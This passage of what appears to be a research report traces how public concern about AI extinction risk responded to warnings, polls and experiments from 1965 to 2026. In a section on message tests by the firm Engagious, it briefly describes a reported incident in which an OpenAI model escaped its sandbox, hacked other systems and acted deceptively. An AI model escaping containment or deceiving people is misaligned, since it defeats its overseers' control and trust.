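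If a president dismisses the danger while prominent opponents stress it, levels of concern in the two parties should diverge, beginning with the supporters who follow the news most closely. The national average might not change. Suppose 46% of each party is concerned, and the split raises this to 56% in one party and lowers it to 36% in the other. If the parties are equal in size, the average is still 46%, and someone who saw only that figure would conclude that elites had no influence. Detecting the split requires results by party and by attention to news. Independents, whom many of these experiments leave out, should follow either party less closely and may rely more on experts.

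The size of any change is harder to predict. The jumps of 20 points or more in the trade experiment came from people who had read an argument and an endorsement moments before answering, on a subject most of them had never considered. Skytte's results and the limited reach of ordinary news suggest that a typical warning would move opinion by a few points. A sudden reversal by a party's own leaders could move it more, as happened in Denmark. The effect on how much priority people give the issue should be smaller still if Lenz is right that people repeat their leaders' views without voting on them.

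## AI extinction risk from early speculation to the open letters, 1965 to 2023

For most of its history, the claim that AI could end humanity got little publicity, so repetition and elite cues had little chance to spread it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would surpass people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He was more hopeful than alarmed, and wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He mentioned the danger only when he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

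Films brought the idea to many more people than the paper did. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity, says Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. *The Terminator* followed in 1984.

In the 2000s a small circle began to argue seriously that AI could cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, the astronomer Martin Rees published a book in 2003 on whether humanity would survive the century, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded an Oxford institute on humanity's future in 2005. Newspapers took little notice. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the British press for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The first dated from 2007, and by 8 June 2023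 there were about 200, an average of roughly one a month. The search would have missed articles that described the danger in other words. When Rees and two others founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies.

### Hawking, Musk and the letter of 2015

World-famous people took up the claim in 2014. On 1 May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They were responding to *Transcendence*, a new film about AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, tweeted that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors,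 was the only one of these people who had made his career in AI.

More AI researchers joined them in signing an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on such risks, and published on 12 January 2015. The first signatories, about 150 in all, included the founders of DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. They called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, in much milder terms than Hawking or Musk had used. The organisers hoped to win over researchers who thought the media exaggerated the danger.

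*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed earlier studies of the press, which agreed that coverage of AI began growing quickly between 2014 and 2016. Most also found its tone positive overall, so the warnings reached people among many cheerful stories about business, healthcare and education.

The earliest poll listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) came eleven weeks after the letter. From 30 March to 2 April 2015, Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four per cent were worried, 16% very and 28% somewhat. Monmouth had not asked the question before, so the poll cannot directly show how much a year of warnings from Hawking and Musk had changed public opinion.

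The breakdown by group suggests they had achieved little. Among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 44% were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. College graduates were more than twice as likely as people with a high school education or less to have heard a lot (21% against 8%), but only about half as likely to be worried (28% against 54%). People who were worried despite having heard nothing must have drawn on something other than recent news, such as films, a general distrust of machines, or the interviewer's description of computers that think for themselves.

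### The rise before the letters of 2023

Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated the question with 805 adults from 26 to 30 January 2023. This time 55% were worried (25% very, 30% somewhat), a rise of 11 points. The interviews ended seven weeks before the pause letter, so none of that year's letters can have caused the rise.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the change. The published margins of error, ±3.1 points in 2015 and ±5.7 in 2023, give a margin of about ±6.5 points for the change. Only the 2023 margin includes the effects of weighting, but if weighting increased the 2015 margin by the same proportion, the margin for the change would still be only about ±7.7 points.

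Over the same eight years, Americans' views on the other effects of AI hardly changed. The share expecting more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share expecting harm to jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Growing pessimism about AI in general therefore cannot explain the rise in worry about the threat to humanity. That rise is what one would expect if the warnings of Hawking, Musk and others had gradually persuaded people.

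But the people who followed AI news were again no more worried than the rest. The share of adults under 35 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45%, the largest increase of any age group, but the share of them who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, worry rose from 49% to 61%. If news about AI had caused the rise, worry should have risen most among the young. However, these subgroups are too small to rule out chance, and YouGov's online polls found more concern among younger people. Its youngest respondents were the most concerned in April 2023, and in YouGov's earlier *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*, 38% of adults under 30 thought AI would put human life at risk, compared with 17% of those over 65.

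Monmouth's two polls also don't show when the rise happened. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months before the second poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of it or similar products. ChatGPT could have produced the whole rise in those two months, but earlier polls make that less likely. In 2017, according to AI Impacts, 50% of Americans told the pollster Morning Consult that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, almost exactly Musk's phrase, although people tend to agree with a bare statement of that kind. In April 2019, the television station KREM reported a Scott Rasmussen poll of 1,004 registered voters in which 57% saw AI as a threat to the human race. These questions are too different from Monmouth's to form a trend with it, but they show that about half of Americans would already endorse such a claim years before ChatGPT.

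### New speakers in 2023

ChatGPT's launch increased news coverage of AI more than any earlier warning had. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label the situation each sentence described, such as making a statement or issuing a warning. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 38% to 45%. Combined with the growth in volume, this implies that such articles increased from about 50 a month to about 380. Labels for warnings tripled as a share of all labels. References to statements and to people in leading positions also grew, which suggests that readers were getting more elite cues as well as more repetition.

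Few of these articles were necessarily about extinction. Two people who read a sample of the danger sentences attributed most of the change to specific misuses such as fraud and to vague references to "AI risks". The vague references roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sample by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased far more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, ranks existential risk fifth of six categories of AI risk by amount of coverage. Someone who followed the news casually in 2023 would have heard much more about AI and some of its other dangers than about extinction.

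The people making the claim also changed. In January 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". In October Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. *Taking control* (2023) quotes both. Unlike Hawking and Musk in 2014, Altman and Amodei were in charge of building AI systems that the public had begun to use.

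The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and Russell signed again, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when news outlets first covered it and eventually more than 30,000. It focused more on propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control than on extinction.

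Geoffrey Hinton came closest to being a convert. He had shared the prize with Bengio, and according to Fortune (2026), he left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had thought that AI with general abilities was 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Newspapers called him a godfather of AI, presumably because few readers had heard of him.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures that day, including those of Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei signed too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words because the signatories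 did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. The statement is an unusually clean example of an elite cue because it contained eminent names, the word "extinction" and almost no argument.

News organisations carried it widely. The New York Times ran a story the same day, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), and the cover of *TIME* for 12 June read "The End of Humanity". Techdirt's *2023*, which is hostile to the year's coverage, describes that coverage as a competition for the most outlandish headline. In a June article that OODA Loop excerpted, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote that an extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point" within six months.

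Some eminent people disagreed in public. A week after the statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Rees, who had been writing about threats to humanity for twenty years, told *The Independent* on 4 June that AI would not bring about the death of humanity. The public therefore heard scientists disagree, but not along party lines.

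Governments were the last new group to join the public discussion in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded to the May statement by saying that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 1 and 2 November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

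### How Americans responded

| Date | Event or poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2015 | First open letter | |
| 30 March–2 April 2015 | Monmouth, 1,005 adults | 44% worried about a threat to human existence |
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | |
| 26–30 January 2023 | Monmouth, 805 adults | 55% worried, same question |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
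| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | 28–29% worry a fair amount or more about AI in daily life |
| Early May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google | |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | |
| 2–3 June 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,407 adults | 32% worry a fair amount or more, same question |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | 43% concerned, same question as in April |

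Headline polling figures for concern about AI in 2023 were 55% in January, 46% in April, 61% in May and 43% in November, but the pollsters asked different questions. For the 61% figure, which comes from the AI Impacts list, Reuters/Ipsos asked whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could be harmful enough to risk humankind's future. Monmouth asked whether machines could eventually pose a threat. YouGov asked whether AI will cause the end of the human race, which is a much stronger claim.

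The best evidence for the year comes from two YouGov polls that used the same wording. YouGov (2023) found 46% of respondents concerned on 3 April. On 20 November, YouGov found 43% concerned (18% very and 25% somewhat). Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the change is a little under 3 points, so the apparent 3-point fall may or may not be real, but a meaningful rise is unlikely.

By the bell-curve conversion, a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations would have raised concern from 46% to 50%, and a shift of 0.17, the average in repetition experiments that compared separate groups of people, would have raised it to about 53%. The November poll was large enough to detect either increase. Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and the summit all happened between the two polls, so any effect they had on concern had disappeared or been cancelled out by late November.

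Between April and November, the share who were not concerned at all rose from 17% to 23%, well beyond the margin of error, while the share who did not know fell from 13% to 11%. Some people who had no view in April may have decided by November that they were not concerned. The order of the questions probably matters little. The April respondents had just read a question quoting the pause letter, and different questions may have preceded the one in November, but YouGov's retest in April put the letter question after the extinction questions and again found 46%.

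Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed Americans three days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May, and showed them its text. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked instead whether they supported it, 58% did and 22% opposed it. Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of every age group agreed. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from a survey of 2,000 citizens on 1–5 June, found that 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure.

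People can agree that a risk deserves priority without thinking it probable, so even a majority this large isn't clear evidence that the statement succeeded. Rethink Priorities also asked the same respondents to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. The average was 26% and the median 15%, because a minority gave very high numbers. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. Neither survey measured how many people would have agreed with the statement before anyone famous had signed it. In July the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found 70% agreement among voters, but its sample and questionnaire differed from the earlier ones, so this isn't evidence of growing support.

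For a measure of change, Rethink Priorities repeated its April question about daily worry. The share who never worried about the negative effects of AI fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. To summarise the whole distribution, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen June respondent was more worried than a randomly chosen April one, counting ties as half:

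$$P = P(\text{June} > \text{April}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{June} = \text{April})$$

This figure would be 50% if nothing had changed, and it was 52%. That corresponds to an effect size of about 0.07 if opinions form a bell curve, and the researchers could not rule out that there had been no change. This is a very small change after both Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, especially as respondents answered within days of the headlines. However, the question covers every bad effect of AI, so it could miss a shift in views about extinction alone. Support for a six-month pause also barely changed, from 57% in April for YouGov's plain wording to 56% in June.

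### Britain

British polls show a different pattern. When YouGov asked Britons to pick three likely causes of human extinction from a list, the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022. In early June 2023, days after the extinction statement, it was 17%. AI was the only cause on the list whose share had risen since February 2022.

Gradual persuasion by Hawking and Musk is an unlikely explanation for this, since six years that included most of Musk's warnings had added only two points. A sudden effect of ChatGPT, the 2023 warnings, or both fits better, but the poll came too late to separate them. The share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. People appear to have ranked AI higher among possible catastrophes without becoming more likely to expect one. A question about concern might miss this change,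 which a pick-three question would register.

In the same survey, 64% of Britons also wanted government contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Much of that increase came before ChatGPT, so normalization may have begun well before people counted AI among the most likely causes of extinction.

### Why a year of warnings left concern where it was

The simplest explanation is timing. YouGov first polled Americans on AI extinction risk twelve days after the date on the pause letter and four months after ChatGPT appeared. If the second encounter with a claim adds most to belief, as the experiment by Hassan and Barber suggests, many people may already have had that second encounter. In that case, the warnings of May and November would have come too late to matter much, even if those of March had raised belief. No American pollster asked the same extinction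 question shortly before and shortly after the pause letter, so the letter's effect is unknown.

The April figure may also have been a temporary peak. People answer polls based on what is on their minds, and in the first days of April that included a much publicised letter. A jump in concern in late March, followed by a decline that new warnings partly offset, would produce roughly the two YouGov results. Months of using ChatGPT for homework and emails without any disaster could also have calmed people, although YouGov found in April that frequent users of AI were more concerned than other people.

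Films can explain why worry was so common in 2015 among people who had heard nothing about AI, but not why it grew afterwards, unless newer technology made the old stories seem more plausible. Voice assistants, self-driving cars and finally ChatGPT could all have done that. This would account for a rise in worry among people who paid no attention to experts, and the Monmouth results suggest there were many of them.

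The elite cues themselves may also have been weak. Hinton had changed his mind against the apparent interests of his employer, which ought to make a speaker persuasive, but the public hardly knew him. In a poll from around that time, 67% of Americans had no opinion of Altman, compared with 12% for Musk. A cue from an unfamiliar person depends on the listener accepting a job title as proof of expertise. Readers of the more detailed reports would also have learned that other experts disagreed.

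The polls suggest that most American concern predated the first letter of 2023. Monmouth's January poll shows this for a milder question, and earlier polls suggest that roughly half the country was already receptive by 2019. ChatGPT probably added some concern. The evidence that the letters had a lasting effect is weaker, and there is evidence against the idea that each new warning raised concern further. Pew's measure of general unease about AI did jump between December 2022 and August 2023, but its question doesn't mention extinction, and concern about jobs or fraud could have caused the increase.

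The poll results influenced some of the people who had been giving the warnings. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had spent a decade worrying that talk of extinction from AI would sound like science fiction. Its article *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* called YouGov's 46% surprisingly high and suggested that the charity might no longer need to worry so much.

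## Experiments that showed people warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters in 2023 did not control who had heard about the pause letter, so their polls could not isolate its effect. An experiment can do so by showing a warning to some people and withholding it from others. YouGov ran a small experiment in its April retest, within three weeks of the letter. It randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first version asked only whether they would support or oppose a pause. The second began by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one, and quoted the leaders' fears. The third added the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

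Support was 57% for the plain version, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders, and 60% when it also mentioned the critics. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20%. The 4-point difference in support between the first two versions is within the margin of error, which is more than 7 points with about 333 people per version. The test could easily have missed a modest effect, because a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 11 points or larger.

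The leaders' version also contained an argument and named nobody, so it was a poor test of the effect of a famous name. Many people who read the plain version must have already heard about the letter. The wording that produced 61% had produced 69% in YouGov's larger poll a few days earlier. The two polls asked different questions beforehand and sampled slightly different populations. Those differences, or the fading of the news, apparently mattered more than the mention of the leaders.

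### Headlines and articles

The largest experiments on extinction warnings tested the complaint that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines shown to different groups would differ only in content.

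Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 0.28 points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the difference was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. The question was ambiguous because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. For existential risk, they emphasise the effect on perceived capability, and someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to.

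The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. The third experiment did not reproduce this drop, and all four of its groups, including the people who had just read about extinction, thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

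A longer text on more familiar harms had a larger effect. In May 2024 researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel matched to the census. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words that predicted either good or bad effects of AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. The control group read only a definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the bad-news article made people's expectations of AI's impact 0.80 points more negative, and the good-news article made them 0.40 points more positive. The bad-news article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the good-news article had no significant effect on it.

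The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. They could not apply that rule to the control group, which had no article, so the groups they compared were not quite alike. The exclusion also means that the measured effect is for people who read the article attentively, while in ordinary life many people would have read only the headline.

Very short warnings seem to have little effect. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, some participants saw a one-sentence warning that AI brought many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% in this group and 58% among those who saw no message. Some participants also saw pictures, including frightening AIs from films.

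Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much more alarming material. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 100 Americans to read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI, and kept the 97 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions before and after reading. Afterward, they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not. For confidence in testing, the Bayes factor was 37.

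Hou and colleagues got an inconclusive result for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to extinction. They asked different questions about this before and after the reading, always in the same order, so differences between the questions could have hidden a change or produced a false one. The finding on safety testing has the same problem. The result for AI's overall effect on society is the most reliable because that question was identical both times.

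The Doomsday packet was a side test in a larger experiment. The other 718 participants read neutral descriptions of AI, some of which used human terms (a model "thinks" or "decides"). This wording made little or no difference to most answers. Content seems to matter more than wording, at least in a single sitting.

### Before and after a warning

Several studies, like the Doomsday test, questioned the same people twice and had no control group. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven real news items about AI risk to seven groups of 50 Americans. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose in every group, by 4 to 11 points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

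Participants also listed three likely causes of extinction before and after the item. Depending on the item, between about 30% and 52% added AI to their list or moved it up. This is a weak test of belief, because people who have just read an article about AI have it on their mind. The answers given beforehand are more informative. About 12% of participants named AI, up from 7% in a similar study in December 2022. The group's later *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a much higher figure.

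Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked people in a small pilot how their own concern had changed. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said they were much more concerned. This doesn't mean that the material persuaded 79% of them, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the author hopes for, and "more concerned" doesn't show how concerned they were before.

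The most detailed before-and-after study took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and they could match 89 people across both surveys.

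People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares describe as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average is a better guide to the size of the change. It rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

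| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Did not change | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard little beforehand moved the most, which is consistent with early encounters with a claim adding more to belief than later ones. But they were also hearing the arguments for the first time, and this survey cannot separate the two explanations. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, so people who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew before, which would exaggerate the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

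Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, leaving hardly any room for a further increase. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

The audience was unusual, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title and their median starting answer was about 50%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. The change in the audience's answers is therefore a poor guide to how the general public would respond. Also, 40 people answered only beforehand, and some may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of those 40 changed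 their minds, the average rise falls from about 6 points to a little over 4 across all 129 people.

The missing control group matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else was likely to change anyone's view of AI during that hour. The event very probably caused the change in the answers. However, a control group could have measured how far answers drift when people are asked the same question twice. Some of the rise may also be politeness towards a speaker who was still in the room, a pressure that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove. Soares also co-authored the survey, which is a reason for someone with no stake in the result to repeat it. With those reservations, the event seems to have made an already worried audience somewhat more worried.

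### Tests by groups that want people to act

Campaigners have mostly wanted to know which warning works best, rather than whether a warning changes belief. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

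Of the six messages, those about jobs and children scored highest and the one about existential risk scored lowest, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues use the result to argue that campaigns should talk about nearer harms. But a forced choice gives only relative scores, so the existential risk message might still have persuaded people, and nobody measured their beliefs before or after.

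*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to react to a script as they listened. The July 2026 script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

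For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering.

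This suggests that an event can persuade people whom a famous name does not. It is far from proof, because Engagious gives no scores or group sizes and also changed other parts of the script. For instance, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film and dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber. Different people also heard the two versions, weeks apart.

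### The same warning from different speakers

To measure a speaker's effect, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them. Very few have done this with warnings about AI. No published experiment appears to have attributed the same extinction warning in turn to a scientist, a company head, a politician and a religious leader.

The experiment closest to this report's topic concerned AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a short text on AI's environmental benefits or harms, credited to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5.

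| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The numbers are differences from the control group. They depended heavily on what the message said and hardly at all on who delivered it. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other outcomes, but the messenger clearly affected only one, the preference for a fridge with AI features. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be chance. The text on environmental harm also made people expect AI to be worse for humanity in general, by 10.5 points, so a warning about one danger can evidently lower opinions of AI more broadly.

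Speakers may still matter. The journalist was passing on scientists' findings, so both versions carried some scientific authority. Neither speaker was famous or belonged to a party, and the experiments on foreign policy suggest that a party label matters most where the parties already disagree. People also may not trust AI scientists as much as the design assumes. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, reports that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, though with less political division.

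The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items from several outlets and concluded that trusted outlets were more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups, where concern rose least. But each outlet published a different story, and effects varied even within *Time*. Its article with Yudkowsky's demand to shut AI development down raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, while its other article raised it by about 4. A Fox News article on Hinton's warning that AI might wipe out humanity produced one of the smallest rises, so even a warning from one of the field's most eminent scientists did not guarantee a large effect. Each group had only 50 people, so none of these comparisons is precise.

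Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a better test in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied both what a message about AI said and who delivered it, and measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models. They did not cover extinction, though the design would suit extinction warnings equally well.

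The AI experiments provide the least evidence about politicians as speakers. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. They asked whom AI would help and harm economically, then grouped respondents statistically by their patterns of answers. They found four sets of beliefs, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). People who saw AI as a threat favoured restrictions to protect jobs, and optimists favoured retraining. These views already partly followed party lines, and the researchers concluded that politicians could exploit them.

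That conclusion is a forecast, because the survey didn't show respondents any messages from politicians. It measured divisions that a politician could use, but not how far people would follow one. The survey was also about jobs and prices, where people can see themselves as winners or losers. Extinction has no winners, which might make it harder to turn into a party issue, although climate change became one despite having few obvious winners.

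One practical reason for the shortage of messenger experiments is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two versions of a message, researchers need about this many people for each version:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share who agree. If about half agree and two speakers' effects differ by 3 points, the formula gives nearly 4,400 people per speaker, or about 17,500 for four speakers. Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined had fewer than 17,500 participants.

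### Sizes compared with party cues and repetition

These studies used different scales, so the table allows a rough comparison by showing each change as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. For example, a rise of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.25 out of 4, or 6%. The last four rows come from the experiments on repetition and party cues described earlier.

| What people met | What they rated | Change as a share of the scale |
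|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3% to 7% |
| Talk and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | Probability of extinction or lost power | 6% |
| News items on AI risk (Existential Risk Observatory) | Concern | 7% to 15% |
| Article on AI's everyday harms | AI's expected impact | 13% |
| Text on environmental harm (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment | 15% |
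| Absurd statements, shown five times | Truth | 2% |
| Trivia, shown once before | Truth | 10% to 12% |
| Sceptical climate claims, shown once before | Truth | 10% to 12% |
| Backing from one party instead of the other (Cohen) | Support for a welfare plan | 39% to 47% |

Among the studies with a control group, the extinction headlines had a smaller effect than the texts on nearer harms. The headlines also moved opinion less than showing people a trivia statement once beforehand, but more than showing them an absurd statement five times. Perhaps readers treat extinction as something between trivia and absurdity. However, the repetition figures are probably too high for a fair comparison, because those experiments, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's, did not compare separate groups of people.

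If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is a guess, the headlines shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is close to the average effect in the few repetition experiments that also compared separate groups.

The effects of Cohen's party cues were much larger than all of these, but the modest effects that Skytte found with real articles are a fairer comparison for a warning that people come across in the news. The 4-point difference YouGov found when it mentioned the technology leaders would also be modest, if it was an effect at all.

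None of the AI-warning studies described here measured beliefs again after a delay. Kestin and Soares questioned their audience at the end of the evening, and the other researchers questioned participants within a single session. If the 6-point change at Harvard faded at the same rate as the effect of the persuasive conversations with AI systems described earlier, about 1 point would remain.

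## Warnings and public concern, January 2024 to August 2026

No experiment has followed people through years of warnings about AI, but repeated polls offer a rough substitute. YouGov asked its extinction question in the same words at least six times between April 2023 and April 2026. During those three years, the warnings became less prominent, then more prominent again, and new people began to make them.

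### What people heard

No warning in 2024 attracted as much attention as the extinction statement of the year before. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that listed human extinction among the risks of AI and asked companies to let staff discuss these risks openly. Hinton, whom the public had hardly known in 2023, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October and repeated his warnings in the interviews that followed.

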